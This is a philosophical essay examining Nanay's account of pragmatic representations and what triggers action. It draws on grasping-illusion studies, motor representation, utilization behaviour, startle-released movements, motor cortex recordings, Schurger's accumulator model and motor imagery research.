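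Defenders of the two-streams hypothesis suggested that the effect on grip might instead arise because people steer their fingers around the surrounding discs as if these were obstacles. In the usual display, the small discs are too close to the target for fingers to fit in between, which might make people open their hands wider regardless of how big the target looks.

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this explanation on 144 people in four laboratories, with a design reviewers had approved in advance. They varied the size and distance of the surrounding circles independently. If people were avoiding obstacles, they should have opened their hands wider for nearby circles, whatever their size. Instead, they opened their hands wider for small circles far away than for large circles close by.

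In the traditional display, the maximum grip averaged 69.1 millimetres when the disc was surrounded by small circles and 68.0 when it was surrounded by large ones. Making the disc itself a little over a millimetre wider would change the grip by about as much. When Kopiske and colleagues adjusted each measure for how steeply it rises with real size, the illusion was about as strong for grasping as for judgement. They also gave each participant two discs that differed in size by about 4 per cent but looked nearly equal in their different surroundings. Participants' grips for these two discs did not differ reliably.

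This is good evidence that the Ebbinghaus illusion affects grasping, but Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, still hold that its effect on grip is minimal. They argue that people's habit of looking at the target does not explain why the effect is so small.

Nanay knew about the earlier criticisms and told unconvinced readers to substitute another illusion, such as the Ponzo. The evidence supports that advice better than it supports his original example. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* reports that two-handed grasping resists the Ponzo and Wundt–Jastrow illusions. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used a modified diagonal illusion that changed people's judgements of size by about 10 per cent but had no effect on their grasping.

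Smeets and colleagues' explanation is awkward for Nanay, though. They think that to grasp something is to move each digit to a position on its surface. Most size illusions change how large an object looks without changing where its parts seem to be, but the Ebbinghaus illusion changes both. If this is right, you may be able to grasp a cup without representing its size, as long as you represent the places where your finger and thumb will touch it. It is then an open empirical question whether size is an action-property of grasping. A grip that escapes an illusion also wouldn't show that you have a second, more accurate representation of size, because the grip might depend on positions that you consciously perceive correctly.

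Bruno and Uccelli (2024), in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing*, found a further complication using the Uznadze illusion, in which a ball seems smaller after you have seen or felt a larger one. The illusion affected people's grip, had no effect on it or affected it in reverse, depending on conditions such as whether they saw or felt the first ball. The samples were small (ten people, with ten more in a partial replication), but the proposed explanation is plausible. It is that planning a grasp draws on a representation of your own hand as well as of the object. If feeling a large ball makes your hand seem smaller, you will open it further.

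This fits Nanay's view that action-properties relate objects to the agent's body. It is also another reason not to infer two representations of the object whenever grip and judgement disagree, since a mistake about your hand could produce the same disagreement.

### Representations that both describe and direct

When someone in the kitchen shouts "Dinner!", they are both informing you that dinner is ready and telling you to come and eat. Ruth Millikan calls representations with both directions of fit *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks some mental states are like this. Andy Clark, Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod have described action-guiding states in similar terms. On this view, perceiving a cup might already include a prompting to grasp it, and a separate trigger might be unnecessary.

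Nanay holds that pragmatic representations only describe. He says that as long as we distinguish the component that represents the world from the component that moves us, the first doesn't have to direct anything. But this presupposes a distinction that Millikan's view calls into question, and Nanay recognizes that he has to justify it.

Nanay's main argument is that directive content is unnecessary. To lift the cup, you need to represent its position, size and weight, but you don't need to represent it as something you *should* lift. He also doubts that evolution would have equipped simple animals to perceive what they should do. He grants that people sometimes experience objects as inviting action; the psychologist Kurt Koffka wrote of fruit that says "Eat me". But Nanay thinks this invitation, like the promise of warmth in the heater knob, is part of what we are aware of, and gives us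 no reason to attribute directive content to the unconscious state that guides the hand.

This argument shows that a purely descriptive state would be enough for lifting a cup, provided that something else moves you. A state that both described and directed would also be enough, and it might not need anything else to move you. For a simple animal, one state with two functions could well be more efficient than two states with one function each. The word "should" also makes Millikan's proposal sound more demanding than it is, since people come to the table when they hear "Dinner!" without forming a view about their obligations.

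A pushmi-pullyu representation might not make the trigger redundant. You can hear "Dinner!", understand that it is a summons, and finish your paragraph first. So a state can direct you to do something without settling when you start. To eliminate the trigger, Millikan's side would have to make the stronger claim that the representation itself motivates you, so that anyone who has it begins to act unless something prevents them.

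Nanay points out that people often perceive an object's action-properties without acting. That seems right, but a defender of the stronger claim, that the representation is intrinsically motivating, could answer that something was preventing them. In Norman and Shallice's model, for example, typing inhibits the schema for reaching. This answer is coherent, but it needs evidence of the inhibition other than the fact that nobody moved. Otherwise, no case of inaction could count against the claim.

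### Motor representations of outcomes

The pragmatic representations described so far represent the cup as it stands on the desk. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that some states that guide movement represent outcomes, such as grasping the cup. They call these states *motor representations*.

Their evidence comes from experiments that vary movements and outcomes separately. To grasp something with ordinary pliers you close your hand, but with reverse pliers you open it. Researchers have found markers of motor processing that accompany grasping with either tool. Other markers differ depending on whether someone grasps a thing to eat it or to put it somewhere else, even when the grasping movements are alike.

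Such a correlation alone does not show that anything *represents* the outcome. Butterfill and Sinigaglia add that information about the outcome would be useful for planning and checking movements. The best way to grasp a heavy frying pan depends on whether you are about to carry or empty it. Predicting where the pan will go is also much simpler than predicting what every joint will do, since the hand alone has over twenty degrees of freedom. This makes their conclusion reasonable, though an argument from usefulness is not decisive.

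They deny that motor representations are just small intentions, because the two differ in *format*. A map and a list of directions can give the same route in different formats, and some tasks are easier with one than with the other. The format of motor representations seems to have bodily limits built in. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they do worse if the position would be awkward for a real hand. Rotated letters produce no such effect. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do not show this difference between hands and letters.

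The difference in format leads to what Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the interface problem. If you intend to pull a lever, the motor representations guiding your arm should be of reaching for and pulling that same lever, and this match should not be an accident. But nobody knows how the brain might translate between the two formats. Their solution is that an intention can include a demonstrative, as in "do *that*", which refers to an action through a motor representation. In the same way, the instruction "follow this route" can refer to a line on a map without describing it.

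Nanay accepts that people sometimes represent outcomes but denies that they must do so to act. He also objects that representing an outcome means representing a situation that does not yet exist, which may be beyond many animals. This worry is reasonable for simple creatures such as Frankfurt's spider, but less persuasive for animals in general, because several of the experiments on representing outcomes used recordings from monkeys' brains.

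If motor representations of outcomes are common, Nanay faces two difficulties. A representation of a grasp that has yet to happen resembles an intention much more than a perception, so the representational component may not be purely descriptive. Motor representations also give his opponents a better candidate for the non-perceptual state in the basketball argument. That argument treats that state as something the thrower forms on the basis of what she sees or believes. A motor representation that changes as she practises would explain her improvement without a second perception of the basket.

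### Optic ataxia and the testing of contents

Brain damage can separate perceiving an object from acting on it. von Gal (2023) describes patients with visual form agnosia, who have difficulty building representations of objects but can still grasp them, and patients with optic ataxia, who can represent objects but have difficulty acting on them. The agnosia patients fit Nanay's view well, since their pragmatic representations seem to work even though their conscious perception does not.

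Patients with optic ataxia are harder to classify. Omoge may ask too much in demanding that Nanay explain why their pragmatic representations are wrong, since you can identify a faulty part without knowing why it failed. But these patients may not misperceive the cup at all. They would also miss it if they perceived its position correctly but could not use this perception to direct the arm. Kopiske and colleagues also note that researchers still disagree about how far studies of such patients support the two-stream hypothesis.

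Foxall and Pinheiro raise a more general problem about how psychologists could find out what a pragmatic representation represents. Nanay adopts a version of "success semantics", an idea of Frank Ramsey's, on which a belief's content consists of the conditions under which the actions it leads to would succeed. He thinks the idea works for pragmatic representations even if it fails for more complex beliefs. Foxall and Pinheiro reply that psychologists must establish what a representation's content is before they can test whether the representation is correct, and would have to do so by asking people. What people say expresses their beliefs, so psychology would still need beliefs. If the contents are too fine-grained for people to report, psychologists can only infer them from the behaviour that the representations are meant to explain.

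They seem to underrate what psychologists can measure without asking anyone. In the experiment by Kopiske and colleagues, the grip was widest about three-quarters of the way through the movement, before the fingers touched the disc. The grip also widened by about 0.9 millimetres for every extra millimetre in the disc's size. Researchers could infer a represented size from this and use it to predict something else, such as how a person would adjust their grip with a different tool. The inference would be circular only if researchers could predict nothing new from it.

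However, the same measurements suggest a problem for success semantics. The maximum grip was nearly 70 millimetres for discs about 30 millimetres wide, so someone who represented a disc as a millimetre too wide would still pick it up. The action's success therefore cannot settle whether they represented the disc as 30 or 31 millimetres wide, even though the difference showed in their grip.

### Acting without representations

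In *Are minimal representations still representations?*, Gallagher doubts that actions need their own representations. Clark, Mark Rowlands and Michael Wheeler had each suggested that action involves at least a minimal kind of representation, but Gallagher argues that none of the kinds they proposed applies to action itself. He prefers to explain action by continuous, self-organizing causal interactions below the level of the agent's thoughts and intentions.

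This view is attractive partly because reaching depends so closely on the object reached for. We usually expect a representation to work even when the thing it represents is absent, as a map of Paris does in London. The process that controls your reach for a cup seems different, because it keeps responding to the cup and to your moving arm. Once we have described those interactions in detail, we can fairly ask what calling part of them a representation adds.

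Nanay agrees that we should not explain simple actions by sentence-like states in the head, but he thinks this is no reason to abandon representations altogether. He also suggests that his opponents could accept most of his account by asking which properties of the cup a person's perception is *sensitive to*, instead of which it represents. For the cup on the desk, the disagreement then looks partly about wording.

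The disagreement is less clearly verbal when the object is out of sight. In the study by Kopiske and colleagues, participants wore glasses that turned opaque once their finger or thumb had moved 20 millimetres. Their grip was widest about seven-tenths of a second into the movement, and it still matched the size of the disc, which they could no longer see. So something inside them must have preserved information about the disc. Gallagher could reply that a causal process can continue for a moment without representing anything, just as a ball keeps rolling after you let go of it.

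That reply seems to fit another of Nanay's cases less well, in which you wake in a pitch-dark bedroom and reach for the light switch. He says mental imagery guides your hand, and allows purists to call imagery "quasi-perceptual" instead of perceptual. You may not have seen the switch since yesterday, and you can still be wrong about where it is.

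## Evidence that being ready to act and starting to act come apart

The novelist Robert Musil described in his diary how he at first failed to turn over in bed. Lying on one side, he thought that he ought to turn. The thought came and went among others, such as that his foot was getting stiff and the pillow hot, and he noticed with some dismay that he still hadn't moved. He told himself off, but still nothing happened. Then, "in an unguarded moment", he turned over. He became conscious of the movement only once it was under way. He often remembered such a movement starting in some part of his body, such as his feet, and drawing the rest along.

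Nanay, who quotes the entry in *Between Perception and Action*, thinks Musil had the pragmatic representation all along and moved only when the conative component was added. That may be right, but the diary doesn't establish it. Musil reports a thought that he *ought* to turn, whereas a pragmatic representation would have to represent things like how his hips lay on the mattress. He may well have had one of those too. Perhaps, like Brand's man under the ceiling, he also didn't much want to move, at least until his foot got stiffer.

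A better test would measure readiness without relying on self-reports. Evidence of the opposite failure, in people who start acting too easily, would also help.

### Patients who use whatever they see

Damage to the frontal lobes can cause *utilization behaviour*, which François Lhermitte described in 1983. Patients tend to use any object in view. They may climb into a bed in the middle of the day, open an umbrella indoors, or put on glasses over the pair they are already wearing. They do these things skilfully, with the right grip, so their pragmatic representations seem to be intact.

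Lhermitte held objects out to his patients, and some of them explained that they used the objects because they thought he wanted them to. An ordinary belief and desire might account for that. So in 1989 Tim Shallice and colleagues observed a patient while the examiner was busy with something else, and found that the patient also used objects that were merely lying nearby.

On the usual explanation, healthy people have a mental state that suppresses the actions that objects would otherwise trigger, and these patients have lost it. This implies that seeing a bed moves all of us to climb in, and that most of us suppress the action. Nanay proposes instead that the patients' conative component is oversensitive, so that forming a pragmatic representation triggers it immediately. He argues that this explanation doesn't need a suppressing state, and that researchers now associate the damaged areas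 (the inner surface of the frontal lobe and its connections to the striatum) more with starting and organizing actions than with inhibiting them.

Neither reason seems strong. Healthy people also inhibit movements they are preparing, as Nanay himself reports in discussing spinal reflexes, so the suppressor is not posited only to explain these patients. We can learn little from the location of the damage if one area can contribute both to starting actions and to holding them back.

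In Norman and Shallice's model, losing inhibition and lowering the threshold can lead to the same action, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. In the tea example, inhibition from typing held the activation of the schema for reaching at 0.4, below its threshold of 0.7. If you lose the inhibition, the activation rises to 0.8 and you reach. If the threshold drops to 0.35 instead, an activation of 0.4 is enough and you also reach.

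The explanations predict different results when a patient has to press a key as soon as a light comes on, with no tempting objects in view and so nothing to suppress. If the trigger is oversensitive, the patient should react unusually fast and often press the key before the light comes on. If only the suppressor is missing, the patient should react at a normal speed but struggle to stop when a second signal cancels the first. Frontal damage can slow people down in general, so these patients should be compared with patients who have similar damage but leave umbrellas alone. Researchers could also measure inhibition directly while a patient looks at an object they have been asked not to touch. If the inhibition is normal and the patient picks the object up anyway, Nanay's explanation looks better.

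Nanay points out that people who believe in the suppressor can still accept the distinction between the two components. So even a clear result would show what goes wrong in these patients without settling whether the distinction is good.

### Movements released by a loud noise

Healthy people also start early when startled. In 1999, Josep Valls-Solé and colleagues asked people to make a simple movement as soon as they saw a signal. When a very loud sound accompanied the signal, people moved about 70 milliseconds sooner than usual, and the movement kept its normal form. Valls-Solé and colleagues suggested that the sound had released a movement that was already prepared.

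In that experiment, the sound came when people meant to move anyway. *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation* reports that an earlier sound could set off the planned movement as much as 1,500 milliseconds before the person intended to make it. People often described these movements as involuntary, and when the sound came in the last half-second before they meant to move, they mostly couldn't hold the movement back.

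This is much better evidence of readiness than Musil's diary. A full second before they meant to move, these people had prepared the movement in enough detail that a bang could release it, even though the bang carried no information about which movement to make.

Researchers still disagree about how the sound does this. Some think it reaches the stored movement by a fast route below the cortex, bypassing the normal process of starting. Others think it works through the normal process, in which activation builds up as the planned moment approaches and the movement starts when the activation reaches a threshold. On this view, a loud sound adds to the activation, just as people generally react faster to loud signals than to quiet ones. This would explain why people find it hardest to hold back when the sound comes late, since they are already close to the threshold.

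If the second view is right, being ready to act and starting to act might be lower and higher levels of the same activation. Cases of readiness without starting would then be easy to find, but they would not be evidence for Brand's two components. To get that evidence, we need to know whether *what* someone is about to do and *when* they do it can vary independently.

A further difficulty is that these movements don't seem to be actions. People said that they hadn't meant to move when they did, and it is natural to believe them. Yet they had planned exactly that movement, and something set it off, much as with Davidson's unnerved climber. So a representation plus any trigger at all isn't enough for an action, and Brand cannot define the conative component merely as whatever starts the movement. It has to start the movement in the right way, which is the problem Davidson already faced.

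### Eighty milliseconds of waiting

People asked to reach for a target as soon as it appears take at least a fifth of a second to start. Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer (2016), in *Independence of Movement Preparation and Movement Initiation*, tested whether they need that time to prepare by making them start before they would have chosen to.

Ten people moved a cursor from a central point to one of eight targets around it. At first they started moving as soon as they saw the target, on average 212 milliseconds after it appeared. Then they heard four tones, half a second apart, and had to start moving on the fourth, whatever they had seen by then. The target appeared at an unpredictable point in the 300 milliseconds before that tone. If it appeared very late, people could only guess. Haith and colleagues compared trials to work out how long a person needed to see the target before they could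 reach in the right direction.

People needed about 130 milliseconds to be ready to act. When they were free to start as soon as they liked, they waited roughly 80 milliseconds longer than they needed to. All ten participants did this.

People occasionally set off in the wrong direction, mostly on trials with unusually short reaction times, which suggests that they sometimes started before the right movement was ready. This should never happen if the brain waits until a movement is ready and then adds a fixed delay. Haith and colleagues could predict the pattern of errors by assuming that the time a movement becomes ready and the time it starts vary independently.

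One typical participant's movements, for example, became ready after 132 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 19) and started after 201 milliseconds (standard deviation 28). The gap between the two times averages 69 milliseconds and, if the times are independent, has a standard deviation of about 34 (the square root of 19² + 28²). Zero is about two standard deviations below the average gap, so the person would start before the reach is ready on roughly one trial in fifty. Without the extra delay, this would happen on half of the trials. The delay is therefore a safety margin, which people would need only if readiness did not itself start the movement.

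A commentator named Weinberg objected that people take longer to respond when a task is harder, which suggests that starting depends on how far preparation has progressed. Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer reply in *Response to Weinberg Journal Club* that he has confused deciding with preparing. They suggest that while a person is deciding, the motor system keeps a movement prepared for whichever option currently looks best. On this view, the person starts moving only after committing to an option, so a hard choice delays the start even though some movement has been ready the whole time.

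This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but their answer to a second point is weaker. Participants who were slower to prepare also tended to start later. The correlation of 0.43 was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, this is hardly evidence against a connection. Haith and colleagues add that their model allows for the connection anyway, because someone who is generally slow to prepare should also start later on average.

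The time people need to prepare and the time they take to start do seem to change together over the long run. According to Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related increases in reaction time result from slower preparation, not delayed initiation*, older people react more slowly because they take longer to prepare. If starting were completely independent of preparation, slower preparation would make older people less accurate without making them start later. It seems that people adjust their usual starting time to how long they usually need to prepare, but that the two times vary separately from one reach to the next.

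Past experience can also keep people from adjusting when they start to move. *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations* describes an experiment in which people had to plan a complicated path for each movement. Later they saw the path in advance, which should have let them start sooner, but they still started late. An analysis of their movements suggested that they were now planning the easier way but had kept the habit of waiting. If so, when you start depends partly on what you are used to, and can change even if your reasons and readiness stay the same.

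Preparing and starting aren't fully separate in the other direction either, because what triggers a movement can affect how it is carried out. *The quick and the dead* describes a game in which ten people pressed three buttons in sequence, sometimes on their own initiative and sometimes because their opponent had just moved. They made the same movements about 21 milliseconds (9 per cent) faster when they were reacting. They still rarely won that way, since noticing the opponent's move took about 200 milliseconds.

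### A signal in motor cortex for when to move

Recordings from monkeys suggest how one brain area could separately handle which movement to make and when to make it. In *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* (2016), Kaufman, Seely and colleagues trained two monkeys to reach for targets on a screen, often around virtual barriers. The monkeys saw the target, waited up to a second for a go signal, and then reached. Most recording sessions involved 27 different reaches, and one involved 108. The reaches were straight or curved and differed in direction, distance and speed.

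Nearly every neuron fired differently for different reaches, so looking at neurons one by one would not reveal a signal that was only about timing. Kaufman and colleagues instead treated each neuron's firing rate as a mixture of components that all the neurons share:

*r*ₙ(*c*, *t*) = *w*ₙ₁*x*₁(*c*, *t*) + *w*ₙ₂*x*₂(*c*, *t*) + …

Here *r*ₙ is the firing rate of neuron *n*, *c* is the reach, *t* is the time, each *x* is a component, and each *w* is how much that component contributes to the neuron's firing rate. A component reflects timing alone if it rises and falls in the same way whichever reach the monkey makes. Such a component doesn't have to exist, and Kaufman and colleagues didn't find one when they repeated the analysis on recordings they had scrambled in various ways.

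In the real recordings, this component was the largest. Between 89 and 98 per cent of its variation was the same for every reach. It changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved, well before the muscles became active. On individual trials, the timing of this change predicted how quickly the monkey would react (correlation of about 0.8). The component did not simply track how fast the monkey moved, and muscle activity showed no comparable component.

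Kaufman and colleagues compare this with an artificial neural network trained to reproduce the monkeys' muscle activity. The network first receives an input that differs for each reach and puts it into a suitable starting state. A second input, the same for every reach, then starts the movement. The network developed a timing component much like the monkeys'. So a signal that carries no information about the movement can start the right one if the system is already in the right state. Kaufman and colleagues say they don't know whether the monkeys' brains work this way. The component they found in the monkeys might also be an effect of the trigger rather than the trigger itself, since they recorded the change in motor cortex, not its cause.

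The monkeys in this experiment were all waiting for a signal, so the waiting itself may have produced their readiness. To test this, Lara, Elsayed and colleagues, in *Conservation of preparatory neural events regardless of how movement is initiated*, compared reaches after an enforced delay with reaches that monkeys started when they chose and reaches made as an immediate reaction. They found the same preparatory activity before all three, though it could be very brief. The Churchland Lab's *Movement Preparation* page explains that neural activity varies along separate dimensions during preparation and movement, which lets researchers detect preparation even without a delay.

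These results are evidence against the idea that starting to act is just a higher level of readiness. In the monkeys, the activity that specifies the reach and the activity that tracks its timing vary separately. But Kaufman and colleagues found that the same neurons contribute to both, in different proportions, with no separate group for each.

### Urges and movements from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of a conscious patient to find out which areas they must avoid. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven such patients. When the surgeon stimulated the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulation of the left parietal cortex made them feel that they wanted to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had done so, although their muscles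 had shown no activity.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the reverse effect. The patients moved their mouths or limbs and then firmly denied having moved.

In the first result, patients felt a desire to move, which sounds conative, but they did not move. A felt urge is therefore not enough to trigger a movement. In the second, patients moved without knowing it. Some process in their brains must have triggered the movement, but there is little reason to call it an action. These patients were even further from acting than Penfield's, who at least felt their hands move.

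In an earlier study, Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) stimulated the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and patients reported an urge to move. At some sites, a stronger current then produced a movement. This makes the urge and the movement look more like weaker and stronger effects of one process than like two separate processes. However, a stronger current also spreads further, so it may have reached cells that the weaker one missed.

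### Noise and a threshold

In most of the reaching experiments, the person or monkey moved in response to a cue, but you reach for your tea without one. The closest laboratory equivalent is a task that Benjamin Libet made famous in the 1980s, in which people watch a fast clock and press a button whenever they feel like it, without planning the moment. Scalp recordings show a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the *readiness potential*, which can begin a second or more before the movement. People say they felt the urge to move only about 150 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

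Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation, in which the build-up is largely noise. Let *x* be how close someone's motor system is to starting the movement. In a standard form of such a model, *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

*I* is a constant push, which comes from knowing that you have to move at some point. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* back down, more strongly the higher *x* is. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number each time (usually between −2 and 2) and *c* sets the size of the noise. The movement starts when *x* reaches a threshold.

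Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is 0.1, *k* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, *x* would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and stay there, so the person would never move. Here is what noise might do over 0.4 seconds, starting from that balance.

| Time (seconds) | *x* at start | Push minus leak | Noise | *x* at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0.200 | 0.000 | +0.047 | 0.247 |
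| 0.1–0.2 | 0.247 | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.229 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.229 | −0.001 | +0.038 | 0.266 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.266 | −0.003 | +0.041 | 0.304 |

The person moves at the end of the fourth interval, when noise takes *x* over the threshold. The push has not changed, and this noise is smaller than the noise in the first interval, which did not produce a movement. It is enough only because *x* was already high.

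The model also explains why the readiness potential looks like a plan unfolding. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the signal leading up to it. A river's average height over the days before its floods would show a steady rise, even though on most days the river goes up and down. Likewise, *x* has nearly always been rising before it crosses the threshold, because otherwise it wouldn't have crossed.

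Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before pressing the button. They then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people, and the model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. This is fairly impressive, since they hadn't chosen the settings to fit the brain recordings.

They also tested a new prediction. If *x* is always fluctuating, it should sometimes be high when nobody is about to move, and people should react fastest when it is near the threshold. So they interrupted people at random with a click that meant "press now". In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative (the direction of the readiness potential) for the fastest third of reactions than for the slowest third. Because people couldn't predict the click, this difference could not have come from preparing for it.

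A more recent experiment supports the idea that the commitment to move comes late. Fifteen people looked through nature photographs. Sometimes they pressed a button to see the next one, and sometimes it appeared by itself after a similar wait. The usual slow build-up preceded the button presses, but computer programs trained to detect an upcoming press from the scalp recordings did little better than chance until about 100 milliseconds beforehand. Earlier studies that seemed to predict movements much sooner had compared the moments before a movement with earlier moments in the same trial, a method that produced apparent success even with simulated data that contained no signal.

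This result counts against the idea that the brain has made its decision a second in advance. It also counts slightly against the accumulator model, because if *x* tends to be high before a movement, a program should be able to do somewhat better than chance before the last tenth of a second. Perhaps single-trial recordings from the scalp are too noisy to show it. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a signal does not prove there was none, and that pressing a button and waiting for a picture differ in more than one way.

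Other evidence also fits a late commitment to moving. *The StartReact Effect on Self-Initiated Movements* notes that the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord does not seem to become more excitable until the last 50 to 80 milliseconds before a self-initiated movement. But none of this evidence shows that Schurger's model is the right one. A rival view has no accumulator and holds that the brain's slow electrical fluctuations come first and that people are more likely to move during one phase of them.

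### Is the trigger a mental state?

Nanay asks which mental state is new when you reach for the tea. If something like the accumulator model is true, there may not be one. You already had the thirst, the intention and a prepared reach. Then a fluctuating quantity crossed a threshold, which is an event that doesn't require an additional mental state.

Brand's conative component then seems to be two things: a standing push, *I* in the model, which your thirst or your intention could supply, and the crossing, which explains why you reached now. We know what kind of thing set off the crossing, unlike the collapse of Davidson's bridge, and that trigger had no particular connection to tea.

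A defender of proximal intentions could reasonably reply that being above the threshold just *is* intending to move now, since Schurger and colleagues call the crossing a "neural decision to move now". The crossing would then be the beginning of a new state, and I think nothing in the model rules this out. But the new state would differ from the one before it only by a small amount of *x*, and it wouldn't explain the crossing, since it consists in having crossed. The crossing also doesn't settle that you will move. Schurger and colleagues compare it to tipping the first domino in a row, when somebody could still remove one further along.

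It is also unclear how many actions are like this. Libet's task gave people no reason to press the button at one moment rather than another. When people do have such a reason, as when the light turns green, the push may change, and noise may matter very little. Even in the tea case, some of what looks like noise in a recording could have content, such as a passing thought about the tea, because "noise" here means whatever the model doesn't explain.

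### From motor cortex to the mind

The recordings from monkeys don't directly show Brand's two components, one for what and one for when. Kaufman's components are directions in which a single pattern of activity can vary, much as a climbing plane's single motion can be described as a northward speed and an upward speed. Two of these components could belong to two mental states, to one state with two features (as Searle would say), or to processes that we shouldn't call mental at all. A signal that is the same for every reach could still have content, since it might mean something like "now".

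The monkeys' preparatory activity depended on which reach they were about to make, including whether its path was straight or curved. This activity seems more like a representation of a movement than a perception of a target, so it is not quite what Nanay calls a pragmatic representation. The evidence that people and monkeys can be ready to act without starting therefore supports Brand's view more than Nanay's, and it supports Butterfill and Sinigaglia's view of motor representations at least as well as Brand's.

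The experiments also provide little evidence about reasons for acting. The monkeys worked for juice, and the people had agreed to do as they were asked. All of them presumably wanted something throughout, and nobody tested what would happen if they didn't.

There is also good evidence that people can be ready to act without starting, because they can have a movement prepared for over a second and not make it. There is much less evidence that they can start without being ready. When Haith's participants started too soon, they lacked the right representation, but it isn't clear that they had none. On a few trials no target appeared and they had to move anyway. They most often moved to the far right or the near left, which were probably the easiest directions for the arm.

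## Motor imagery as a partial trigger

If a movement can be ready for a second or more before you make it, something has to explain why you make it when you do. Nanay's "Motor Imagery and Action Execution" (*Ergo*, 2020) proposes that motor imagery is part of the explanation. Roughly, if your brain rehearses the reach for the tea, you become more likely to reach. Nanay does not think the rehearsal is enough by itself to make you move.

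### Motor processing without movement

Nanay models motor imagery on sensory imagery. When you see an apple, light hits the retina and sets off processing in the visual cortex. When you visualize one, similar processing occurs without the light. In action the order is reversed, since processing in the brain's motor areas comes first and the movement comes last. Nanay therefore defines motor imagery as the last stage of motor processing when no movement follows. This definition covers more than the conscious, deliberate imagery people usually have in mind, as when you close your eyes and imagine yourself grasping an apple. You need not be aware of motor imagery or produce it on purpose, just as a tune can run through your head without your wanting it to. The primary motor cortex may also be inactive, as long as a neighbouring motor area is active.

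This definition seems to include too much. Someone who has just lost the use of an arm and tries to lift it has motor processing without movement, but is trying to move, not imagining it. The definition also has difficulty with the monkeys that waited for a go signal, whose motor cortex was already preparing a particular reach. If the experimenter had cancelled the trial, that preparation would have ended without movement and so would have counted as motor imagery. This matters because Nanay's argument depends on preparation and imagery having opposite effects on the spinal cord.

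It is also odd to call something a trigger if, by definition, no movement follows it. *Mental Imagery* (Nanay 2023) better defines motor imagery as motor processing that does not *directly* trigger movement. On this definition, motor imagery can still make a movement more likely indirectly.

Shepherd, in *The nature of mental imagery*, objects that the definition is not informative enough. Planning a movement involves brain areas as far apart as the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, so it is often unclear which processing counts as "motor". He also cites experiments in which a demanding second task disrupted the timing of imagined movements more than that of real ones, which is hard to explain if imagining a movement is just making it with the output switched off. Shepherd thinks motor imagery is a store of practical knowledge about actions, which people build up by practice and draw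 on when they rehearse.

His evidence, like most of Nanay's, comes from people who were imagining on purpose. But when you suddenly find yourself reaching for the tea, you haven't been imagining the reach on purpose. Involuntary and perhaps unconscious imagery may have the same effects as deliberate imagery, as Nanay's account requires, but this needs separate evidence.

### Reflexes before a movement

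When a doctor taps the tendon below your kneecap, your leg kicks. The strength of a reflex like this shows how excitable the nerve cells are in the relevant part of the spinal cord. Nanay bases his argument on how such reflexes change before a movement.

1. While someone is preparing a movement, the reflexes become much weaker, which stops the nerve cells from firing too early.
2. Shortly before the movement begins, the reflexes become stronger again.
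3. If spinal excitability stays low, the body does not move. Raised excitability is therefore necessary for starting an action.
4. Motor imagery also raises spinal excitability, and people who are only imagining do not move. Raised excitability is therefore not sufficient.
5. Imagining certain simple movements makes people more likely to make them, while imagining a different movement interferes with starting.
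6. So motor imagery probably helps to start actions, by raising spinal excitability.

Steps 3 and 4 show only that imagery and action have an effect in common. They would be true even if imagery never led to movement, so the argument depends mainly on step 5. For the claim that imagery makes movement more likely, Nanay relies mainly on two studies, by Rodrigues and colleagues (2010) and by Stins and colleagues (2015). Both measured how much people's bodies swayed while they imagined moving. But people who are standing always sway slightly without meaning to. A change in sway shows that imagery can affect posture, but it doesn't show that imagery can start an action.

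The evidence for interference, from Ramsey and colleagues (2010), is closer to what Nanay needs, because it concerns the start of an action. However, it shows that the wrong imagery can interfere with starting an action, which does not establish that the right imagery triggers one. Nanay himself says that the findings cover only some simple movements and do not suggest that imagery reliably leads to action.

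In a more striking example, a parlour trick, you hold a weight on a thread and imagine it swinging. It may start to swing, because your fingers make tiny movements that you don't notice. *Why motor imagery is not really motoric* (Bach, Frank and Kunde, 2022) explains the Ouija board in the same way. Here imagery does seem to set off a movement, but people find these tricks uncanny because they don't think they are moving anything. It is doubtful whether these movements are actions, as it is with the movements that a loud noise releases.

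### Which part of the pathway?

Step 4 is also open to doubt. Researchers can test a spinal reflex by tapping the tendon or by stimulating the nerve electrically, and Nanay notes that the pattern in steps 1 and 2 holds only for taps. The electrical test bypasses the sensors inside the muscle, and other factors, such as caffeine, also affect its results.

*Electrical Spinal Stimulation, and Imagining of Lower Limb Movements* reports that some studies using the electrical test found a stronger reflex during imagery and others a weaker one. *Effects of Sensorimotor Rhythm Modulation on the Human Flexor Carpi Radialis H-Reflex* lists eleven such studies with inconsistent results, including some that Nanay cites in support of step 4. It suggests that participants imagined in different ways, some picturing the movement and others imagining how it would feel. Nanay could set aside all the electrical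 results and rely only on studies that use taps, but fewer studies would then support him.

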